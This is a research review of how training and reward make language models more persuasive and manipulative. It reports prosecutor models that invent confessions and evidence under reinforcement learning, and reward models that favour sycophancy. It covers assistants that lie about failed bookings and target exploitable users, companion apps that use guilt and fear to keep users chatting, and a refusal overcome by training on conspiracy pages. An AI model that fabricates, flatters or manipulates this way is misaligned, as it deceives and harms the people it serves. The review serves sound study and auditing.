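In one experiment, researchers assigned 835 American adults to five groups. Each person read a text on each of ten political questions, such as whether Washington, DC should become a state, and rated their agreement before and after. The control group read a single sentence stating the position. The other groups read texts that a model had adapted to each reader's age, politics, values and other personal details.

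| Texts | Readers | Average attitude change |
|---|---|---|
| One neutral sentence | 156 | 0.056 |
| Model trained on conspiracy pages | 164 | 0.103 |
| Same, then fine-tuned on persuasive arguments | 175 | 0.178 |
| Same, then trained on preference pairs | 176 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4 | 164 | 0.055 |

To measure the effect of a training stage, the researchers divided the difference between two groups by the typical spread of individual results, a measure called Cohen's $d$. For fine-tuning on persuasive arguments,

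$$d = \frac{0.178 - 0.103}{0.254} \approx 0.30.$$

The effect is modest, and its plausible range with groups of this size is about 0.09 to 0.51. The estimated gain was largest among readers who initially agreed least with the position, and close to zero among those who agreed most.

Preference optimisation added almost nothing ($d = 0.03$). For this stage, Dalmiere and colleagues paired arguments for the same claim and trained the model to prefer the one that had changed more minds. The result doesn't rule out a useful effect, because the plausible range runs from about −0.18 to 0.24. The pairs also came from the same collection as the fine-tuning examples, so they offered little new information, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, was at most a tenth of that in the previous stage.

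### Why a larger effect doesn't show more tactics

Dalmiere and colleagues measured what readers believed but not which tactics the texts used. The fine-tuned model may have changed more minds by using more expert endorsements or appeals to emotion, or by writing more clearly, making better use of readers' personal details or sticking to the question.

Training on short arguments could plausibly make a model more persuasive by keeping it on topic, without adding any tactics. *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2024) tested messages from 24 models on almost 26,000 Americans. The only feature that reliably predicted a model's persuasive effect was whether its messages were coherent, on topic and argued for the assigned side. Message length and the amounts of moral and emotional language were not reliable predictors. A model that has just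 learned to turn blog titles into conspiracy pages might often wander off topic, and training on short arguments could correct this.

The instructions may also have differed between groups. In the training examples, Dalmiere and colleagues told the conspiracy model to give its opinion and the later models to make a text more persuasive. If they reused those instructions to generate the participants' texts, some of the difference between groups came from the instructions.

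Dalmiere and colleagues used training on conspiracy pages to overcome the model's refusal to make texts more persuasive. They had started with a version of Llama 3.1 8B that someone had already altered to refuse fewer requests, but it still refused this one. The result of 0.30 therefore applies to a model that had already lost much of its tendency to refuse and had been trained on the writing of conspiracy websites. The alarmed, certain tone of those pages might make persuasive training more effective or leave less for it to add.

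To separate the two influences, the researchers would need a model trained only on the persuasive arguments and another with neither kind of training. The study included neither model, and the researchers did not register their plan publicly in advance. Someone could check whether tactics changed by labeling the tactics in the texts that participants read and comparing their rates between groups.

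### Old habits or new ones

The results of fine-tuning on harmless arguments mostly support the view that fine-tuning brings out what a model has already learned. Arguments about 56 ordinary claims can't have taught the model the case for a conspiracy theory, so it must have learned that material earlier. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to use it.

Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a base model on 10,000 general examples of following instructions, with no special training in persuasion. The political messages it wrote were about as persuasive as those from Meta's tuned version of Llama 2 7B, which had far more extensive training. The model had probably learned much of its ability to argue during pretraining, and mainly needed fine-tuning to learn how to carry out the request.

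In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) tested seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models for such a hidden ability, in this case explaining by analogy. Xu averaged each model's activations over prompts that requested an analogy and over prompts that requested a literal explanation, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding this difference to the activations of the tuned Gemma 2 9B made it use more and better analogies when asked for a literal explanation. The same method had little effect in Gemma's base models but worked better in the base versions of Qwen2.5, whose developers had included instruction data in pretraining.

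Xu concludes that base models already represent explanation by analogy and that exposure to instructions makes it usable. The first claim is less certain than the second. Subtracting two averages always produces some pattern, and in the base models that pattern might represent the words "using an analogy" more than any skill at making one. Xu ran the control tests only on a tuned model. The second claim is also uncertain, because Gemma and Qwen differ in many ways besides their exposure to instructions.

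The "evil" model's jump from 0% to 82% on plainly harmful claims may reflect the return of behavior learned in pretraining rather than new behavior learned in fine-tuning. The original model had already been through safety training, so its score of 0% doesn't show what its base model would have written. Web text contains plenty of threats and extremist advocacy, and fine-tuning may have removed the restraint that kept such writing out of the model's replies.

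Giving up an answer after a plain objection is better evidence that later training can teach something new, at least in the models Yao and colleagues tested. Reassurance is an intermediate case, because fine-tuning led models to use comforting language that base models could already produce in a largely new situation. The base models rarely comforted forum posters who had behaved badly, but the fine-tuned versions usually did.

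The experiment by Dalmiere and colleagues fits either view, because a larger effect on readers could come from old tactics used more often or from new ones. Researchers could test this better by fine-tuning a base model on harmless arguments that all use one tactic, such as expert endorsement, then counting how often each tactic appears in its answers to unrelated questions. If appeals to fear also became more common, the model must have learned them before fine-tuning, since the examples contained none. If only expert endorsements increased, researchers could check how often the base model had used them in similar answers, to see whether fine-tuning had taught the model the tactic or made it use a known one more often.

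## What reinforcement learning changes

Fine-tuning gives a model examples to imitate, while reinforcement learning gives it only scores. How much more common a tactic becomes depends on how much better it scores than the alternatives and how often the model already uses it.

### How a score selects a tactic

Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward while discouraging it from drifting too far from where it started. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for what this training would produce if it worked perfectly. For a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$,

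$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the reply's probabilities before and after training, $r$ is its score, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the score changes the probabilities. The symbol $\propto$ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1.

Suppose an assistant that is asked whether to get a flu jab cites a doctor in 90% of its replies and frightens the reader in the other 10%. The replies that cite a doctor score 0.5 and the frightening ones score 0.7. If $\beta$ is 10, training multiplies the odds of a frightening reply by $e^{10 \times 0.2}$, or about 7.4, which raises the share of frightening replies from 10% to 45%. That share rises to 86% if $\beta$ is 20 and 98% if it is 30.

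The final share depends heavily on the starting rate. If the assistant had begun with one frightening reply in a thousand, the same three settings would give shares of 0.7%, 5% and 29%. If it had never written one, the share would stay at zero.

Real scores vary from reply to reply, and strong training favours the tactic with the best top scores, which may not have the best average. If most invented statistics are unconvincing but a few are extremely convincing, weak training could make invented statistics rarer, while strong training could make them common.

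### A prosecutor and a stubborn juror

Wei and colleagues tested this kind of selection by training a model to win criminal trials. They used 1,221 cases that London's Old Bailey court heard between 1674 and 1913, each with its own fixed list of evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) had already turned the cases into a persuasion game.

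The prosecutor is a small model, Qwen3, with either 4 or 8 billion parameters. It sees the evidence. The juror is a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which sees only a description of the case and what the prosecutor writes. They play three rounds, and after each one the juror replies and gives a probability of guilt. The prosecutor's reward is

$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f,$$

where $\mu_0$ is the juror's initial belief in guilt, $\mu_3$ is its belief after the third round, and $r_f$ is a score for laying out the answer correctly. A neutral juror starts at 0.5 and a stubborn one at 0.1. If a stubborn juror ends at 0.8, the prosecutor earns 0.7 plus the small format score. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the defendant was guilty or whether the evidence existed.

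Wei and colleagues trained the models for 100 steps on 1,121 trials and tested them on the other 100 trials. With the stubborn juror, the average shift in belief rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model. That juror's belief in guilt starts at 0.1, so the trained prosecutors raised it to about 0.96 on average.

Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, despite instructions that the prosecutors be honest about what they presented. The number of different misaligned tactics per trial grew by only a little over 25%. The prosecutors mostly made heavier use of tactics they already used, so counting which tactics appear would miss most of the change.

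One trial concerned a bag of clothes stolen from a sailor. After the first round, the juror put the probability of guilt at 0.45 and noted that there was no eyewitness or confession. In the second round, the trained 4B model produced a handwritten confession: "I took the clothes. Put them under the bed. Don't tell." It also described surveillance video from a public house, timed at 8:17 p.m. No Old Bailey trial in this period had surveillance video, so the model must have drawn on something learned elsewhere, though the experiment can't show at which stage.

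The juror's instructions help to explain these inventions. The stubborn juror was told to demand "overwhelming, decisive, corroborated evidence" and to discount mere rhetoric. When the real evidence was thin, inventing some was an effective way to meet that demand. Eventually, all or nearly all trials against the stubborn juror contained false information, compared with 73% against the neutral juror. Both jurors were also told that any evidence the prosecutor revealed was true. A fabrication could therefore raise the reward with little risk of the juror rejecting it, which makes the game a harsher test than most conversations with people.

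The habit carried over to two games the models had not trained on. In one, a seller persuades a buyer to view a house, and in the other, a nutritionist advises a patient about energy levels. After training on the trials, the 8B model made more than twice as many fabricated claims in these games as before.

### Which tactics the reward favoured

Wei and colleagues analysed 8,800 runs of the test trials with the stubborn juror to find out which tactics were associated with larger shifts in belief. Some runs used the ordinary prompt, some allowed only one of the 42 tactics, and some listed all the permitted and forbidden tactics.

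A plain correlation between a tactic and the juror's final belief would be misleading, because some trials have stronger evidence and some prompts work better whatever the tactic. The researchers therefore subtracted both influences:

$$\tilde{y} = y - a - b, \qquad r_k^{\text{adj}} = \text{Corr}(\tilde{x}_k, \tilde{y}).$$

Here $y$ is the final belief, $a$ is the typical result for that model and prompt, and $b$ is how much the trial raises or lowers it. Suppose runs with a given model and prompt usually end at 0.60, and a trial with strong evidence adds 0.15. The expected final belief is then 0.75, so a run that ends at 0.85 is 0.10 higher than expected. The researchers made the same adjustment to $x_k$, which is 1 if tactic $k$ appears in the run and 0 if it doesn't. A positive $r_k^{\text{adj}}$ means that runs with the tactic tended to end with a higher belief than expected.

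Misrepresentation, belief coercion and false information had some of the highest correlations, and training increased them the most. Logical appeals and anchoring, which Wei and colleagues consider acceptable, also had positive correlations. This makes sense because the reward depends only on the juror's final number. A sound argument that links a locked room to the theft can raise that number, and so can an invented confession. Training reinforces whichever is easier to find and repeat, and a model can invent a confession even when the case lacks good evidence.

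These correlations don't establish that each tactic changed the juror's belief. The adjustment doesn't account for other tactics in the same run, so a forceful speech could make every tactic in it look effective. The prosecutor also sees the juror's belief between rounds, so it may use a tactic only after it has already persuaded the juror. In a forgery trial, the juror's belief had already reached 0.92 when the prosecutor announced that the probability of guilt was "98% or higher", a statement that Wei and colleagues label belief coercion.

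Belief coercion may also work especially well on this juror. The juror has to output a probability, so a prosecutor who states one gives it a number to copy. Human jurors don't report their beliefs as probabilities, and the same tactic might only annoy them.

### Deliberate fabrication or failure to recognise it

Wei and colleagues call it deception when a prosecutor model presents a claim that it can identify as unsupported, and hallucination when it mistakes its own invention for real evidence. To distinguish the two, they collected fabricated claims from copies of each model saved at steps 0, 50 and 100, and asked each saved copy whether the claims were true.

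One of the two prompts gave only the case, the evidence and the claim. The other replayed the trial up to just before the fabrication, then had the judge interrupt and require a truthful answer for the court record.

Claims from later in training were easier to recognise as false, which fits the move towards bolder inventions such as the confession. But later copies were worse at recognising any given set of claims as false, and all the copies did worse while still playing the prosecutor. Wei and colleagues conclude that fabrication comes from both deception and hallucination.

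The evidence for hallucination is weaker than it looks. A model that calls its invention true mid-trial may have failed to recognise it, or may be staying in character. The sets also contained only fabricated claims. If training made a model more likely to answer "true" to everything, its score would fall even if it could still tell real evidence from false just as well. Including real evidence in the test would help to rule this out.

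### Rules and clean examples

Wei and colleagues first tried to prevent the misaligned tactics by adding rules to the prompt that defined everything the prosecutor could and couldn't do. They also fine-tuned some models on 614 example trials without misaligned tactics, which came either from the same model or from the more capable GPT-5.4-mini. The table shows how much each remedy reduced the number of misaligned tactics per trial before any reinforcement learning.

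| Remedy | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 6.2% | 13.8% |
| Rules and the model's own clean examples | 19.2% | 27.2% |
| Rules and GPT-5.4-mini's clean examples | 45.1% | 16.4% |

The improvement faded during 100 steps of training on belief shift, although the models that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini still used fewer misaligned tactics than the others. The formula would predict this, because clean examples lower a tactic's starting rate, but training raises it again if the tactic still scores higher.

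Even when a model stated the rules in its reasoning, it did not always follow them in its argument. In an assault trial from 1849, one model listed the forbidden tactics and noted that it would make "no false claims". It then presented a threatening letter that did not exist and gave a date for it.

### Charging for each tactic

The next remedy changed the reward. A tactic classifier read each run, and the prosecutor lost points for every misaligned tactic that it found:

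$$r = \mu_3 - \mu_0 + 0.1\,r_f - 0.3\sum_k x_k.$$

Each misaligned tactic carries a penalty of 0.3, equal to the prosecutor's gain from moving the juror 30 percentage points. Three such tactics would cancel the largest possible gain against a stubborn juror.

The next table gives the results after 200 steps. The middle column shows the fall in the number of misaligned tactics, and the last column shows the increase in belief shift.

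| Model and starting point | Fewer misaligned tactics | Gain in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, rules only | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| 8B, rules only | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| 4B, rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| 8B, rules and GPT-5.4-mini's examples | 60.5% | 48.5% |

The penalty worked, but it made the models less persuasive. Without it, and with the ordinary prompt, belief shift had risen by about 76% for the 4B model and 132% for the 8B model. The clean examples recovered some of the lost persuasiveness, probably because they gave the model effective honest arguments for the reward to strengthen. Wei and colleagues found that combining the penalty with clean examples balanced persuasion and restraint about as well as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 did.

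The penalty reduced coercive tactics more than distortive ones. One reason may be that its size is fixed. A prosecutor who invents six witnesses loses 0.3, the same as for inventing one. The researchers already count fabricated claims, so they could test a penalty for each one.

They also tried teaching the models to recognise fabrications by adding a true-or-false task to training. The false statements included the models' own inventions and real evidence with one detail changed. The true ones included real evidence and paraphrases of it, so that a model couldn't pass by relying on its inventions being shorter. The models became almost perfect at the task but used about as many misaligned tactics as before. The penalty reduced the tactics but didn't improve recognition much. Some of the original fabrications may have been honest mistakes, but correcting those mistakes was not enough while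 training still rewarded inventions.

### The same model as juror and auditor

Qwen3.5-35B-A3B served as the juror, labelled the tactics and supplied the penalties. The prosecutor never had to persuade a human. If Qwen fails to notice a tactic, such as subtly distorting a witness's words, the prosecutor could use it to convince the juror without being penalized.

Wei and colleagues had doctoral students who specialise in language processing check the labels on 30 runs. The students agreed with 95% of the verdicts, and kappa was 0.81, which is high for this kind of task. But they reviewed the model's verdicts instead of labelling the runs independently. The 30 runs also came only from untrained models and models trained with the penalty, not from the models trained on belief shift alone, which fabricated the most. The main result therefore depends on labels for a style of argument that the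 check didn't cover.

When the researchers replaced the juror with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the remedies compared in much the same way, so the results don't depend on a quirk of one juror. They could still depend on something that models share and people don't. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, gave eight models replies from the forum where people invite others to change their minds, and asked whether each reply would succeed. The models agreed only slightly with the people who had received the replies, with kappas from 0.079 to 0.178, and considerably more with one another. They gave too much weight to signs of credibility and too little to emotional appeals. Training against a human jury might therefore lead a model to invent fewer experts and make more emotional appeals.

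### Learning to flatter

Few developers train assistants to win trials, but many train them on approval from paid raters or users. This training can reward flattery, because a person who holds a false belief may prefer a reply that agrees with it.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models, the programs that learn from people's choices and then score replies during training, give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer and collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

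Next, they had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement with the user more likely on questions where the reward model favoured it, and less likely on the others. This mixed effect on flattery may partly explain why preference training changed reassurance so little, and in different directions, in the open models that researchers have tracked across training stages.

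Shapira and colleagues also worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right),$$

where $m_1$ is the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing replies and $m_0$ is the average over the correcting ones. In the flu example, where every reply with a given tactic has the same score, the matching penalty on fear is 0.2, exactly the gap between the scores. The penalty doesn't remove the agreement that the model started with. They haven't trained a model with it, and it would need a reliable classifier for agreement, which is hard to build when a reply agrees only by leaving things out.

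### Half-truths and vulnerable users

Training for user approval can also reward a model for sounding sure. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested shopping assistants before and after training for immediate user satisfaction. Each assistant had a table of product features that the customer couldn't see. When the table didn't say whether a product had the feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that it did in 20.9% of cases before training and 84.5% after. When the table showed that the product lacked the feature, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. After training, the model's claims depended less on what it could work out about the products, though its answers to separate questions suggested that it had not become confused about them.

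The researchers also counted four tactics in the shopping conversations. Paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, rose by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8%, and vague qualifiers such as "many experts say" by 26.8%. On a broader set of assistant tasks, all four rose by less than 10%. These counts are less reliable than those of false claims about products, because human labellers hardly agreed on the four categories (Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa, was 0.03 to 0.18). Still, customers made worse purchases after conversations with paltering, and the link was nearly twice as strong in the trained model.

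In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3 8B, which gave mostly harmless answers. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users who wanted to take drugs or steal. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded. Each round starts from the model the previous round produced, so a reply that is very rare at first can quickly become common.

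In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Its average behaviour across all users would barely have changed. The models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

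Adding safety examples to the training data improved the models' scores on the standard tests but did little to stop the harmful encouragement, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. In the booking task, however, the assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead, which the filtering model was less likely to catch. A penalty based on a tactic classifier carries the same risk, since training will favour any effective tactic that the classifier misses.

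The experiment shows that a simple training method can teach a model to find users with exploitable ratings and take advantage of them. It doesn't show how often this happens in real products, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed their ratings to be exploitable.

### Selecting for political persuasion

The best evidence from real people comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with models instructed to persuade them. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 of these conversations to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind. In later conversations, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive.

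This is selection without reinforcement learning, because the persuading model stays the same, but it favours high-scoring tactics in a similar way. In the flu example, a model that writes 12 replies has a 72% chance of including at least one frightening one. If frightening replies always score highest, their share of the selected replies rises from 10% to 72%.

With two open Llama models, selection increased the persuasive effect by 2.32 percentage points. It raised the smaller model's effect from about 6 points to 9, which matched GPT-4o, a much larger commercial model. Fine-tuning the Llama models on the most persuasive earlier conversations had no clear effect on persuasion (0.26 points). Selection also worked better than preference optimisation, which added almost nothing in the experiment with 835 readers. Selection added less to commercial models, 0.63 points on average, perhaps because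 their possible replies at each turn were too similar for the choice to matter much.

Selection also made the Llama models less accurate. The share of their claims that a fact-checking model rated as accurate fell by 2.22 percentage points, while fine-tuning on persuasive conversations raised it by 4.89 points. Other changes that increased persuasion reduced accuracy more. Telling models to use plenty of facts and evidence was the most persuasive of eight prompts, but only 62% of the claims the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made with that prompt were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 points lower.

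The falsehoods don't seem to have made the conversations more persuasive. The number of checkable claims in a conversation best predicted a larger effect, and selection added about 1.15 such claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues told the larger Llama model to make information up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Inaccurate claims apparently appear when a model has to supply more facts than it can get right.

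In the Old Bailey results, by contrast, false information was among the tactics most strongly linked to belief shift. The difference could arise because the juror was told that every claim was true, while the British participants were not. The prosecutors also invented decisive evidence about a single event, such as a handwritten confession, whereas a false statistic about housing policy rarely settles an argument.

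Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, considers the political results good news because people responded more to evidence and argument than to psychological tricks. He also argues that a model that keeps getting facts wrong should lose people's trust. But participants could only lose trust over errors they noticed. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, prompt and selection would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation in their experiments had five to six such claims, with 16% inaccurate.

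## Auditing deployed assistants by their tactics

The training experiments relied on access to the models and their rewards. Most people use commercial assistants whose developers keep both private, so an outside auditor has to work from what the assistants write and how people respond. The auditor can start by counting persuasion tactics, but needs several more steps to find out whether an assistant manipulates anyone.

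### The steps of an audit

Suppose a regulator wants to compare two assistants that sell plane tickets, after complaints about claims such as "only two seats left at this price".

The regulator first needs a sample of conversations. Company logs would be best because they show what customers ask and how often, but they are private. Without them, the regulator can use test customers who ask typical questions about as often as real customers do. If every test customer hesitated over the price, the sample would probably contain more sales pressure than most real customers encounter.

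A classifier then labels the scarcity claims, and people label a random subset of the sample so that the regulator can correct the rate for the classifier's errors. To interpret the corrected rate, the regulator needs a baseline, such as human travel agents serving similar customers or an earlier version of the same assistant. If human agents mention the number of seats left in 14% of their conversations, a rate of 15% for the assistant is not unusual. It could still be objectionable, because human agents can manipulate customers too.

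Next, someone has to judge whether each use of a tactic suits the setting. For a scarcity claim, that means checking whether it was true. The regulator could sample 200 conversations with each assistant and compare the scarcity claims with the airlines' records.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a scarcity claim | 30 (15%) | 30 (15%) |
| True claims | 29 | 6 |
| False claims | 1 | 24 |
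| Conversations with a false claim | 0.5% | 12% |

The two assistants use the tactic equally often, but only Assistant B regularly misleads its customers. A classifier that has only the conversations can't detect this difference, because true and false claims may be worded identically.

Even a true claim can be inappropriate. The number of seats left is useful to a customer deciding whether to book today, but not to one asking how to cancel a booking after a death in the family.

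Finally, the regulator can test the claims' effect on customers by randomly removing the claims from some conversations, then comparing how many customers book and how many later regret it. Assistant B may do little damage if customers ignore its false claims, while Assistant A's true claims may push some people into booking too hastily.

### Tests designed to provoke bad behaviour

Few published audits include all of these steps. Many use invented conversations that give a model a chance to misbehave, which makes models easy to compare but makes it hard to estimate what ordinary users see.

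For *DarkBench*, Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) wrote 660 prompts in six categories with a model's help and sent them to 14 models. Three of those models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then labelled the 9,240 responses. The table gives the average rate for each category and the range of kappas between the three labelling models and human annotators.

| Category | What the labeller looks for | Rate | Kappa |
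|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text while rephrasing it | 79% | 0.42–0.56 |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | 77% | 0.62–0.72 |
| Harmful generation | Producing dangerous content | 55% | 0.90–0.98 |
| Anthropomorphism | Posing as a person | 35% | 0.64–0.75 |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% | 0.44–0.49 |
| Sycophancy | Bending the truth to support the user's beliefs | 13% | 0.27–0.73 |

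The overall rate was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

The prompts make the 48% hard to interpret. In one, a user who has had a rough day writes "i could really use a friend right now", so an assistant that replies warmly may count as trying to retain the user. In another, the user asks the assistant to fix the grammar of a claim that traditional news outlets are obsolete. A milder rewording counts as sneaking, though it may reflect the same tendency that led models to tone down clickbait when paraphrasing it. The 48% also includes harmful generation, which is mostly a failure to refuse rather than an attempt to influence the user.

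The labels are also uncertain. A second set of automated labels in the appendix puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall rate at 16% instead of 30%, and its user-retention rate at 12% instead of 41%. Kran and colleagues say that the general trends hold whichever model does the labelling, so the comparisons between models are probably more reliable than the rates. The responses can't establish the paper's conclusion that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products, since a preference for a familiar brand name could come from the training text without anyone planning it.

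Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, tested ten newer models in conversations of up to six turns. They collected 809 behaviours, 460 desirable and 349 harmful, from 26 existing benchmarks and from expert submissions. For each behaviour, a model wrote three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. This gave six conversations per behaviour for each tested model, or 48,540 in all. Claude Sonnet 5 played the user, and GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether the behaviour occurred.

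The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of conversations and avoided the harmful one in 53.1%. They differed from one another much more on the harmful behaviours, which GPT-5.6 Terra avoided 68.4% of the time and DeepSeek V4 Flash 29.8%. Some of the worst results concerned the relationship with the user. The models avoided excessive flattery in 36.7% of the relevant conversations, language that could encourage social isolation in 23.3%, pet names in 13.3%, and invitations to keep talking in 1.7%.

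Each of these last four figures appears to rest on 60 conversations, so 1.7% is one conversation in which the judge found no invitation. If the definition of an invitation covers a closing offer such as "let me know if you'd like help with the letter", the result mostly reflects politeness.

The longer format revealed problems that a single reply would not show. In one conversation, a user felt unheard by their sister and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash whether it understood them better. The model at first distinguished its responses from human understanding, but when the user pressed, it called itself a "more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation".

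That pressure was deliberate, as the simulated user had instructions to try to make the model fail. Reviewers on the research team judged that 70.9% of the conversations they sampled put significant or extreme pressure on the model. The benchmark therefore measures how models behave under such pressure, not how often ordinary users encounter that behaviour.

The judge also came from the same family as the two highest-scoring models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. Those models may have behaved better, but a judge from another developer would help rule out favouritism. The majority view of outside experts matched the judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, with a kappa of 0.667. But on four behaviours that several experts rated, the experts agreed only weakly to moderately with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.12 to 0.54), so the correct label was sometimes unclear.

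### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

An audit can also focus on one moment in a real product. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what happens when a user says goodbye to a companion app, which offers friendship or romance with a chatbot. Many of these apps earn more when people stay longer. In three sets of chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a goodbye, and people who had exchanged more messages were more likely to say one.

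The researchers tested six apps. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the chatbot and then said it was leaving. They repeated this 200 times on each app, and two of them read every final reply. They sorted the manipulative replies into six tactics:

- Premature exit suggests that the user is leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?"
- Fear of missing out hints at something the user will gain by staying.
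- Emotional neglect implies that leaving will hurt the chatbot.
- Emotional pressure to respond demands an answer through direct questions.
- Ignoring the goodbye means carrying on as if the user had not said it.
- Physical or coercive restraint describes stopping the user, for instance by grabbing their arm.

PolyBuzz used at least one of these tactics in 59% of its replies, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. Flourish, a wellbeing app run by a public benefit corporation, used none of them. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

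These results fit the idea that a commercial interest in longer sessions encourages clinging, but they don't show how the clinging gets into the replies. A company might train or instruct its chatbots to behave this way. Some of the apps let users create characters, and the researchers chose popular ones, so a character's creator may have written it to be possessive. The underlying model could equally have learned this behavior from fiction. An audit of the replies can't distinguish these explanations.

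De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4 and then said goodbye. The companion answered with a neutral farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time (seconds) | Average extra messages |
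|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 |
| Emotional neglect | 42 | 0.9 |
| Premature exit | 43 | 1.0 |
| Emotional pressure to respond | 55 | 1.5 |
| Physical or coercive restraint | 63 | 1.6 |
| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.6 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer. The researchers assigned the replies at random, so the replies caused the increase. Participants' ratings suggested that curiosity explained why the fear-of-missing-out tactic worked, and that anger led people to send more messages in response to every tactic. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase.

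People who stayed longer often still intended to leave. In about three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the person said again that they were going. Many were just being polite. In a second experiment, fear of missing out worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

In a final study, 1,137 people read a goodbye exchange from a fictional app and rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. Restraint raised their stated intention to stop using the app from 46 to 74 on a 100-point scale. Fear of missing out, the tactic that kept people longest, left it about the same, at 43. An auditor who relied on complaints could easily miss this tactic because it provoked little backlash.

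A tactic classifier might also miss the message in the experiment, "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." It contains no threat, flattery or statistic, and it looks like a way of delaying someone only because they have just said goodbye. The classifier would need to see the previous message too.

### Manipulation with and without instructions

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind conducted the most extensive research to measure both tactics and effects. They tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine studies, covering public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The control group read slanted information cards. The other participants talked to the model, which had a hidden goal and was instructed either to use manipulative tactics or not to deceive them.

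The tasks differed by subject:

- In public policy, participants gave their view on a national issue, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with direct payments. They could then sign a petition and donate part of their bonus.
- In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. They could then ask to see an adviser and invest a real bonus in their choice.
- In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other with a lower risk of side effects. They could then ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial.

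The charities, funds and supplements were all fictitious, and the researchers explained this afterwards.

The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. An automated judge searched only the public policy conversations, because the researchers had checked its accuracy only on that subject. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model instructed to use them and 8.8% of replies from the model without those instructions. Fear, maligning others and guilt were the most common.

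The 8.8% rate suggests that a sales or campaign goal may be enough to bring out some manipulation. Testing a third version of the model with no goal would have measured how often it persuades spontaneously. The researchers also found more of these tactics when simulated users replaced real participants, which is another reason to be cautious about rates from tests such as ImpactBench.

More manipulation did not consistently bring more influence. On public policy, telling the model to manipulate more than tripled the share of its replies that used a manipulative tactic. But the versions with and without that instruction did not differ significantly in their effect on beliefs or on willingness to sign a petition, and both outperformed the cards.

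In finance, the instructed model was better at strengthening people's existing views, but not at reversing them or persuading people to invest their bonus. In health, it reversed more views than the uninstructed model did. The uninstructed model was worse than the cards at strengthening existing views. We can learn less from these results about how often tactics appeared, because nobody counted them in the finance and health conversations.

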